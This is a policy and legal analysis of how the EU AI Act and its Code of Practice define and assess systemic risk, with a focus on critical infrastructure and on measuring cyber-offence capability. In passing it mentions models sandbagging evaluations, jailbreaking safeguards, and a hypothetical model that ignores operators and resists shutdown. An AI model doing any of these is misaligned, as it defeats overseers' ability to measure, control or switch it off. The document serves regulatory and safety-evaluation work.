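| Large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Specified risk (cyber offence) | Always assess it |
| CBRN attacks or accidents | Specified risk | Always assess it |
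| People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Specified risk (loss of control) | Always assess it |
| Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers | Specified risk (harmful manipulation) | Always assess it |
| Major accidents | Example | Consider it; analyse it fully only if it is systemic |
| Other risks to critical sectors or infrastructure | Example | Consider it; analyse it fully only if it is systemic |
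| Risks to economic security | Example | Consider it; analyse it fully only if it is systemic |

The Code's entry on cyber offence covers models that make attacks much easier for newcomers and models that make skilled attackers much more destructive. It mentions several ways a model could do either, such as finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing the code to exploit them, and running many attacks at once.

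The Code's entry on CBRN risks covers "attacks or accidents", but its entry on cyber offence covers only attacks. The compulsory group therefore includes the risk that a model helps criminals switch off a hospital's computers. A model that switched them off by mistake during routine maintenance would put patients in the same danger, but that risk belongs with the examples unless it is part of a wider loss of control.

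A signatory can drop the examples only within limits. Under the Code, when in doubt, it must interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. It must also consider the products and software into which others are likely to build the model, which makes it harder to ignore use in a hospital or a control room. But each extra systemic risk means more tests, documentation and perhaps safeguards, so a company has a commercial reason to find that a borderline risk is not systemic.

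Only the Code treats attacks and accidents differently. A company that has not signed it, such as Meta, has to work from Article 3(65) and the recital, which treat accidents and cyber-attacks equally. Even a signatory could breach Article 55 by wrongly dismissing a risk of accidents.

### Where public safety fits in

Neither the Act nor the Code has a category called "public safety". The Act refers separately to public health, safety and public security, and defines none of them. A poisoned reservoir would mainly be a matter of public health, a train crash a matter of safety, and a terrorist attack a matter of public security, but many events would affect all three.

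This rarely causes a problem, because the Code allows its types to overlap. How the danger arises matters more. Signatories must always assess threats to the public that involve CBRN weapons or materials, large cyber-attacks, uncontrolled models or mass manipulation. They have more discretion over other threats, such as engineers relying on a model's faulty calculations for a dam.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

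The Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities, Directive (EU) 2022/2557. The term covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service. An essential service is one crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

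An annex to the directive lists eleven sectors:

1. energy: electricity, district heating and cooling, oil, gas and hydrogen
2. transport: air, rail, water, road and public transport
3. banking
4. financial market infrastructure, such as stock exchanges
5. health, including hospitals, laboratories and drug manufacturers
6. drinking water
7. waste water
8. digital infrastructure, including cloud services, data centres and telecoms networks
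9. public administration, at the level of central government
10. space, meaning ground stations and similar facilities
11. large-scale food production, processing and distribution

The definition depends on what the infrastructure does, so no authority has to put a power station on a list before it counts. The directive's duties do depend on a list. Each member state had until 17 July 2026 to identify its "critical entities", the operators whose failure would have significant disruptive effects. To judge this, governments look at:

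- how many people rely on the service
- which other sectors depend on it
- how severe and how long a disruption could be
- the operator's market share
- the area affected, including across borders
- whether anyone else could provide the service

The Act has no measure of when a disruption is significant, so these criteria would be a sensible starting point for a provider that has to judge this. Lawmakers did not write them for AI models, however, and the Act does not tell providers to use them.

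### High-risk systems and the operators' own duties

Other rules apply when a utility uses AI to run its equipment. Point 2 of Annex III of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk when operators use them as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This list is much narrower than the eleven sectors. It omits hospitals, banks and food companies, although AI in some medical devices, aircraft and trains can be high-risk under the rules for regulated products.

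The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose. If a supplier sells a system for a use listed in Annex III, adding a human supervisor does not by itself remove it from the high-risk class. If several AI components or agents work together for such a purpose, the Commission treats them as one system.

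Under the draft, a system must meet three conditions to be high-risk, according to the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The supplier must intend it as a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its operator must be one that the government has identified as a critical entity under the directive. The same system can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers whether they have been identified, so a supplier may not know whether its own product is high-risk. An operator can address this by requiring compliance with the high-risk rules when it buys the system.

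The Omnibus also added a sentence to the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component still qualifies, too, if its failure would endanger them. The draft guidelines read the term narrowly for infrastructure and require the system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft:

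| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital infrastructure | Control of fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Prediction of network load |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Traffic analysis that does not change how anyone manages the traffic |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdowns | Demand forecasts; cybersecurity monitoring; early warnings of outages |

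Some of these distinctions are narrow. A system that spots anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it only flags anomalies for a human operator to check. In another example, a system forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission acknowledges that forecast errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but does not consider the system high-risk because the link to the harm is indirect.

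That example shows a gap between the two sets of rules. If the forecasting system runs on a general-purpose model, the high-risk requirements do not apply to it, and the model's provider may conclude that forecasting errors are not a systemic risk. In that case the operator would still have its own duties, but nobody would have to examine the forecasts under the AI Act's safety rules. The Commission opened the draft guidelines to comments until 23 July 2026, so they could still change, and even the final version will not be binding.

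Operators have duties under other EU laws whether they use AI or not. The NIS2 directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires many of them to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. The directive on critical entities covers non-cyber threats, such as natural disasters, sabotage and accidents. Its main duties start ten months after a government notifies an operator that it is a critical entity, which for many operators will be around the middle of 2027. Banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt from those duties, unless national law says otherwise.

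NIS2 requires a grid operator to assess whether it could withstand an attack, while Article 55 requires a model's provider to assess how much its model would help someone carry out that attack. Neither the operator nor the provider can rely on the other to do its part. But the Code lists the balance between offence and defence as a source of risk, so a provider can take into account improvements in operators' defences across the Union.

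### Four cases

The clearest case of a systemic risk is a model that lets a small group attack several grid operators, regardless of how many users the model has. A blackout in several regions would have a significant impact on the market, the group could reuse its method against other operators, and a few people could cause enormous harm.

The provider's best argument would be that attackers could get the same help from an older or free model, in which case the risk might not be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that has not signed the Code could try to exclude the risk from its assessment on that ground, though the recital would make this hard to defend. Cyber offence is a specified risk under the Code, so a signatory could not exclude it and could use the argument only later, when estimating the size of the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable.

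**One model's error repeated across many hospitals.** Several software companies might build tools for summarising patient records on the same model, and that model might sometimes leave out a drug allergy. The error would pass through their products to hundreds of hospitals, which is what "across the value chain" describes. It would also have reach and affect public health. Hacker and colleagues use the term "single-model systemic risk" for cases where many institutions fail at the same time because they depend on one model.

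It is hard to say whether this risk is specific to the most capable models, since weaker models also leave things out, probably more often. A provider could conclude that its more reliable model reduces the risk. One could also argue that hospitals trust a model with patient records only because it is so capable, and that their resulting dependence on it turns a rare mistake into a large-scale one. I find nothing in the Act that indicates which argument should win. A signatory has to consider the risk because it affects a critical sector, but could defend either answer.

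If an AI system adds too much chlorine at a single water plant, the failure is local, and the main protections are the rules on high-risk systems and the operator's own duties. If someone dies, the failure could count as a serious incident under the Act without being a systemic risk.

The answer could change if the fault lies in a general-purpose model that also runs other plants, because the case would then resemble that of the hospitals. It could also change if the model ignored the operators' instructions and kept them from switching it off. The accident would then be evidence of loss of control, which signatories must always assess. The size of the plant might matter as well. An accident at a plant that supplies two million people could set off the kind of city-wide chain reaction described in the recital, but the risk would still have to be specific to the most advanced models.

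Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack on one small firm has no significant impact on the Union market, and criminals carried out such attacks long before they had AI, so a provider does not have to treat one as a systemic risk.

A provider also has to consider what else its model makes possible. If the model lets thousands of unskilled criminals each attack a small firm every week, the total damage could be enormous. The Code mentions lower barriers to entry and the scaling of attacks, which suggests that these attacks count. But it also describes the attacks as "large-scale sophisticated", and a flood of crude attacks is arguably only large-scale. Article 3(65) doesn't require sophistication, so excluding crude attacks would be risky for a provider. An attack on a small firm may also count as systemic if the firm supplies software to hospitals or power companies,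 because the attack could spread to them.

In all four cases, the result depends on words such as "significant" and "at scale", which the Act does not quantify. Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in the institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), says that many of the most important provisions on these models have more than one reasonable interpretation.

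### Is the definition too vague or too narrow?

The concept of systemic risk entered the Act late. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how the rules moved from "high" to "systemic" risk in the political agreement of December 2023. Lawmakers took the word "systemic" from finance, where it refers to failures that spread from one institution to others until the whole system is in danger, as in the 2008 financial crisis.

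Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that lawmakers did not know what general-purpose models would do and used "systemic risk" as a label for that uncertainty. In Carey's view, the law then made the uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. Regulators designed the rules to spare small fish, but scientists later questioned them because catching the largest fish had weakened the genetic stock. The science on AI is even less settled, but the law still has to rely on it.

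Carey's more practical objection is that the Act largely leaves the companies that create the risk to decide what counts as systemic. They have the expertise, but they are likely to favour risks that they can measure. This could help explain why they must assess cyber offence but not infrastructure accidents. It is much easier to test whether a model can exploit a software flaw than to predict how its mistakes would spread through a health system. Carey also criticises the Act's division between models and systems, because a systemic risk may appear only once somebody has built the model into a product.

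Palumbo finds a different kind of vagueness in the Act's list of protected interests, which looks closed but includes "society as a whole", a phrase that could cover almost anything. It is also unclear whether a risk is systemic because it comes from a technological system or because it threatens a social one. Palumbo thinks "systemic" covers both, but sees no accepted theory of how AI models endanger a social system such as democracy. I think this criticism is weaker for infrastructure, because the law defines the sectors, governments have criteria for serious disruption, and engineers have long studied how blackouts spread.

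Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the definition leaves out too much. In finance, systemic risk comes mainly from the way institutions interact, while the Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hospitals might, for example, use different models that all fail in the same way because they were trained on similar data. The Code mentions interactions between models as a possible source of risk, but each provider assesses only its own models. Hacker and colleagues want the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and to say separately which providers have to deal with it. Duties could still be limited by the size of a model or company as a policy choice, without implying that size determines where the danger comes from.

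The compulsory list also narrowed as the experts drafted the Code. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary of a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, lists discrimination as a category in the Code's taxonomy at that time. In a draft that Carey examined, risks to fundamental rights had moved to a group for "potential consideration". The final Code has no compulsory category for them. Hacker and colleagues see the result as a compromise between people worried about extreme dangers and people worried about harms already happening, with providers concerned about the cost of a longer list. Karathanasis fears that companies will exploit the ambiguity by arguing that a serious risk isn't quite "systemic" or doesn't fit a category.

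The argument for an open definition is that nobody can list every risk in advance. If the Act tried to name them all, lawmakers would have to amend it whenever a new one appeared, and models change much faster than EU law. For this reason, Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to interpret the Code according to its purpose. The chairs also want the AI Office to keep publishing guidance and to be able to make emergency updates in rare cases. Carey agrees that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, but says loose ones leave companies unsure what to do.

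For infrastructure, the main weakness seems to be what the Code makes compulsory, more than the Act's open wording. A revised Code could add large-scale accidental failures of essential services to the specified risks without changing Article 3(65). The AI Office could act sooner by telling signatories that it considers such failures a possible systemic risk, because the Code already requires them to consider relevant information from the Office.

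## What steps must an assessment follow?

The Code sets out the procedure, which Article 55 does not specify. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that covers all its models. It then identifies each model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat these steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
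| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | The models that the company builds, sells or uses | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, a schedule of tests |
| Identification | Types of risk, past incidents, information from the AI Office | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios for each |
| Analysis | Scenarios, outside information, test results | An estimate of probability and severity for each risk |
| Decision | Estimates, test results, tiers, a safety margin | Permission to go ahead, or more safeguards and a new round |
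| Monitoring after release | User reports, incidents, outside research | Evidence that the decision still holds, or a reason to repeat the assessment |

### The Framework

In the Framework, the company must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The explanation must include its risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also say when it will run extra tests during a model's development and who is responsible for what. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the company must describe their role.

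Samwald and colleagues also ask the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that expects its next model to be much better at attacking industrial control systems needs to start work on them well before release.

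A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Notification often comes before training starts, so the limits should be written before anyone has test results for the finished model. This makes it somewhat harder to choose limits that suit the results, but the signatory can still change the Framework later. If it does, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days.

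Once the company has a model on the market, it must review the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate or staff are not following it. The review covers whether the procedures suit the models the company expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also list every time the company departed from the Framework and explain why.

### Full assessments and lighter tests

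A full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. It is due again whenever the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Code gives several examples:

- Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have changed what the model can do.
- People have started to use the model in materially different ways, or to build it into different products.
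- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods have appeared, or something has cast doubt on the earlier results.

If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Giving an existing model access to a command line could therefore require a full assessment even though the weights stay the same.

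For its most capable models, a signatory must also repeat the assessment at least every six months and send the AI Office an updated Model Report. It can skip this if the model has not changed since the last report or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The leading developers release new models so often that the rule on releases probably matters more to them than the six-month limit. A signatory can always reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid.

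Between full assessments, the company only has to run lighter tests. It runs them at trigger points it has set in its Framework, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or a new group of users gets access. The tests can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's quality rules for evaluations. If a test shows a jump in hacking ability, the company has to look more closely or carry out the full process.

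### From a list of risks to scenarios

In the identification step, the signatory lists risks, always including cyber offence and the three other specified risks. It must then write scenarios describing how each risk could become real. Under the Code, the signatory decides the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate".

In one possible cyber offence scenario, a criminal gang wants to extort money from an electricity grid operator. The gang uses the model to write convincing emails to the operator's engineers, steals a password, finds a flaw in the control software and cuts off power to a region.

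The choice of scenario affects every later step, because the testers have to match the skills of the attackers in it. If the company chose a lone teenager instead of the gang, it could comply with much weaker tests.

### Gathering evidence and estimating the risk

The first kind of evidence is not specific to the model being assessed. A signatory can search the literature and incident databases, interview experts, survey the public, look for signs of tampering in training data, or study what other models on the market can do. For the grid scenario, it would want to know how often criminals attack grid operators, how often they succeed and what the resulting blackouts cost. It must use this information when designing its tests.

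Signatories must then run model evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets, practical tasks, simulations and "human uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Signatories must also include open-ended testing, where testers look for abilities and behaviour that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. The next section covers the specific tests for cyber-attacks.

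Tests show what a model can do, but not how much harm will follow. The signatory therefore also needs risk modelling, which means working out the steps that lead from the model to the harm. For example, a model that finds a flaw in control software can cause a blackout only if attackers also get into the network, the operator has not fixed the flaw, and the operator's staff do not react in time.

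At the end of the analysis, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express the estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", as a position in a grid of probability against impact, or as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The signatory must use at least state-of-the-art methods, so a bare "moderate" could become hard to defend if other companies learn to produce credible figures.

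### Quality rules for evaluations

In a full assessment, evaluations have to meet three standards of rigour:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the test itself. Testers use large enough samples, repeat their runs and keep the test questions out of the training data.
- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Testers document how the test environment differs from the real world, for example because a simulated grid network has no staff defending it.
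- **Reproducibility:** other researchers get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

A careful test can still understate a model's abilities if the testers do not know how to draw them out. The Code therefore has rules on this work, which is called elicitation. Testers might fine-tune the model, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or let it work longer on each problem. They must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the likely attackers in the scenario, and they must give the model the same kind of tools and software that it will have in real products. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

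The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse the evaluations for most risks and test methods, as an indication of adequate time rather than a fixed minimum. Testers also need enough computing power and engineers who can fix software bugs, because a bug can make a model look less capable than it is. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to its internal workings where appropriate. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code accepts a relevant PhD, the development of a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work as evidence of a team member's expertise.

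The company also has to test any safeguards its decision depends on. This includes trying to defeat them with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) or by training the model to ignore them.

### External evaluators

For each systemic risk, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially or be managed by it. They also need expertise in the risk, secure systems and an agreement to protect confidential information.

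There are two exceptions. The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already dealt with. The second applies if the company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. It can go ahead without them, but must treat the missing evidence as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

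The second exception could matter a lot as long as few organisations can test frontier models. The European Commission promises in its guidelines to take into account that this field is still developing and that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. The AI Office may eventually set out a common approach.

The rule is also one of the Code's more contestable parts. Recital 114 of the Act mentions internal or independent external testing, which suggests that a provider can choose either. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. This position is easier to defend because the Code is voluntary.

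### Relief for similarly safe models

The exception for similarly safe models mainly helps with smaller or cheaper versions of a model that the company has already assessed. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so the new model could qualify for the exception on biological risks but not on cyber offence.

The company must not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on good, light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

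If the new model passes this comparison, the company does not need external evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company does not need to do the six-monthly update either.

A reference model has normally been through a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without one, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A comparison with such a model is only as reliable as the industry's record before the Code, although models from that period are weak by today's standards. In either case, the company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the company's own. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six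 months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Monitoring after release

The analysis continues after release, because users find uses and weaknesses that testers missed. A signatory must collect information about what the model can do and how people use it. It might offer rewards for finding flaws, watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or analyse its usage logs in ways that protect privacy. If the signatory builds products on its model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

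The company cannot see most uses of an open model, because anyone can run the weights on their own computers. It therefore depends much more on public sources and outside researchers.

After releasing a model, the signatory must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Except in rare cases, it may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

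### Risk tiers and the safety margin

After the analysis, the signatory compares the results with its risk tiers. The Code requires it to define these tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. Each tier must be measurable, such as "the model can break into a simulated grid control network without human help in one attempt out of ten" rather than "the model is dangerous to infrastructure".

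Each set of tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached, so that there is always a written limit above the model's current level. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but for other systemic risks, such as a large accident at a hospital or water company, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The signatory must also judge the overall risk, since several risks may each be tolerable alone but intolerable together.

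A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier, but it needs the safeguards that its Framework prescribes for that level. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will take, and a definite threshold makes it clear when they need stronger precautions.

A result just under the limit is not enough, because the decision has to include a safety margin. The margin allows for the possibility that:

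- the model becomes more capable after the assessment, for example because someone gives it better tools
- the tests did not bring out its full ability, or similar assessments have been wrong in the past
- people find ways around the safeguards

The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, only that it must be appropriate for the risk.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the signatory may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable. Depending on the case, it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the identification, analysis and decision.

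The safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, or limiting access to vetted users. They must withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model, so filters on the company's servers are not enough for an open model.

### A worked example: attacks on power grids

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, without the new model, criminals attack grid operators in the Union 20 times a year. Two per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs €500 million. The expected loss is:

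20 × 0.02 × €500 million = €200 million a year

The company concludes from its tests and risk modelling that its model would increase the number of attacks to 30 and the success rate to 5%:

30 × 0.05 × €500 million = €750 million a year

The 5% could come from a simple risk model with three stages. Without the new AI model, attackers have a 20% chance of getting into the operator's office network, a 20% chance of moving from there to the control systems, and a 50% chance of cutting the power before staff react. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that the attack succeeds. If the AI model raises the chance of getting into the office network to 50%, the overall chance rises to 5%. If it also doubles the chance of reaching the control systems to 40%, the overall chance rises to 10%.

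The company has set a limit of €600 million, so it can't release the model as it is. It adds safeguards that it expects to halve the €550 million increase, which would bring the total down to €475 million, under the limit.

| | Without the model | With the model, 5% success | With the model, 10% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks per year | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss before safeguards | €200 million | €750 million | €1,500 million |
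| Increase due to the model | – | €550 million | €1,300 million |
| Expected loss after safeguards | – | €475 million | €850 million |
| Within the €600 million limit? | – | Yes | No |

At a success rate of 10%, the same safeguards leave an expected loss of €850 million. To get back to the limit, the company would need safeguards that remove almost 70% of the increase.

The result changes from acceptable to unacceptable at a success rate of about 6.7%, not far above the company's estimate. If that estimate came from 100 realistic simulated attacks, of which five succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 11% by the usual statistical standard, so the company couldn't tell from the test which side of the limit the model is on. The safety margin matters because of this uncertainty. If the company kept a fifth of its limit in reserve, it would have to stay under €480 million,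 and €475 million would barely pass even if the estimate were exactly right.

Such a limit can also be based on likelihood instead of expected loss. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a cap on how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. If the attacks in the example are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 33% to 79% before safeguards. Many people would find that more alarming than a change in average losses. Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability, because a risk limit directly sets how much risk is too much.

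Testers can measure a model's capability by observing, for example, whether it breaks into a simulated network. To estimate risk, somebody also has to supply numbers that nobody can observe, such as how many gangs will use the model next year. Anderljung later became a vice-chair for the Code, which requires tiers based on capability and lets companies add estimates of risk.

If the model has therefore reached a tier at which the Framework allows access only to vetted users, the company must restrict access even though the expected loss of €475 million is under its limit.

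### Who decides how much risk is too much?

In a real assessment, the company would choose the €600 million limit itself. Neither the Act nor the Code sets such a figure or a maximum level of hacking ability for models. The main objection to the procedure is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much danger everyone else should accept.

Under the Code, a provider chooses the measures it considers "appropriate" and then justifies them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object to this discretion more generally. They accept that it may help the rules adapt, but expect companies to interpret the same words differently and the AI Office to find enforcement harder.

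Raising a related concern about the Commission's original proposal, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argued that judgments about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, with detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. The Code offers little of this for the limits themselves. A signatory may use surveys and public consultations to gather information but does not have to, so the people affected, such as those who would lose their electricity, have no formal say in the limits.

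The Code does not directly explain why it leaves the limits to companies, but its recitals defend flexibility in general. The drafters describe the search for the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". They want companies to develop better methods, and to get credit if they achieve equal or better safety by other means. They also want scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without explaining which parts of the Code these affected.

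The Act itself was probably one reason the Code sets no limit on systemic risk. Lawmakers never set a maximum level, so critics could have argued that a limit in the Code created a new obligation. The European Commission also plans to review the Code at least every two years, and a fixed list of forbidden capabilities could be out of date within months, before the next review.

The companies' freedom is also narrower than the objection suggests. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, a standard the AI Office can apply itself. A Framework must be state of the art, which the Code defines as better than what providers generally accept as best practice. The company must publish at least a summary of its Framework where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a commentary on the Code's third draft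 from a company that hosts open models, welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it made release decisions more transparent.

Once a Framework is public, outsiders can compare it with others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares 12 providers by scoring each on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

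However, a complete document can still be weak. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample Framework that draws mainly on the Code and includes risk tiers, safety margins and a procedure for deciding whether to proceed. METR warns that it does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Separate limits also fail to cap the combined risk from several companies' models, and even strict and honest companies cannot fix this alone. Suppose four companies release models like the one in the example, and each model adds €275 million to the expected loss after safeguards. Each company stays within its €600 million limit because it counts only its own model, but together the four models raise the expected loss from €200 million to €1.3 billion. The real total would probably be lower, since a gang that already uses one model gains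 less from a second. But no company has to calculate the combined total, and only a public authority could set a limit for all of them.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, does not have to follow these steps or use the Code's terms. It must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the consolidated text of Article 55 reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

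The wording of that passage is now slightly out of date, because it applies to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes. Read literally, it could therefore also cover providers that have signed a code. This is unlikely to matter much, because the same paragraph separately allows providers to rely on codes of practice.

For systemic risks, the gap analysis that the European Commission suggests could sensibly follow the Code's steps in order. The provider would show how it finds risks and builds scenarios, how skilled its testers are compared with likely attackers, where it sets its limits and what happens when a model exceeds them. If it departs from the Code, it would have to explain why the result is at least adequate.

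Some of the steps are difficult even for a non-signatory to avoid, because Article 55 itself requires evaluations and adversarial testing. A non-signatory has more freedom to forgo external evaluators, because it can cite the recital that mentions internal testing. It would then need another way to show that its staff had tested the model rigorously.

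## How is a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks measured?

A provider has to find out how much its model could help someone attack a hospital network or a power grid, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. Cyber offence is easier to test than most systemic risks, because a model can attack an isolated network without harming anyone and a computer can check whether the attack worked. The tests range from exam questions to attacks on real factory equipment. The more realistic tests cost more and take longer, so testers run fewer of them and the results are less precise.

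### Exam questions

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. It measures a model's knowledge of computer security, but a model that can explain a type of flaw may still be unable to find one in a water utility's software.

The best-known public benchmarks barely cover offensive cyber capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify all 194,955 questions, after checking it against 597 questions labelled by experts. Its agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, fewer than two in every 10,000, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

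The paper also gives a coverage figure of 0.8% for cyber offence as a whole. This is generous, because 1,353 of the 1,595 questions behind it concern "lawlessness", a model's tendency to suggest or assist illegal acts of any kind. The total number of questions is inflated too. More than half come from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and the researchers' count of 115,700 MMLU questions appears to include almost 100,000 training questions that developers don't use for scoring. Leaving those out would raise the percentages, but the number of questions on hacking would stay the same.

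The choice of benchmarks limits the result more. Prandi and colleagues started from the tests that five large developers commonly reported, left out those for coding and mathematics, and included no dedicated hacking test. They therefore show that a company can't assess cyber offence with general benchmarks, but not that good cyber tests are missing. The leading developers had plenty of such tests by late 2026.

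### Hacking exercises with a hidden target

In a "capture the flag" exercise, testers hide a short piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. The score is objective, and testers can run dozens of exercises overnight. But the system is small and undefended, and the exercise itself reveals that there is a flaw to find.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses tasks of this kind to measure progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI estimates the time horizon from how the model's success rate varies with task length. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

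AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had time horizons well above that curve.

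These figures are less reliable than they appear. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

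Once the best models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag test for this reason. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, also suggests that capture-the-flag exercises are close to saturation. They remain useful for cheap, frequent checks on smaller models or on a model in training. But for a frontier model, a signatory could hardly claim that they meet the Code's state-of-the-art standard.

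### Flaws in real software

Tests on real programs are harder, since nobody has simplified the programs for the exercise. A model may have to find a flaw, or turn a known flaw into an "exploit", a working way to abuse it. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

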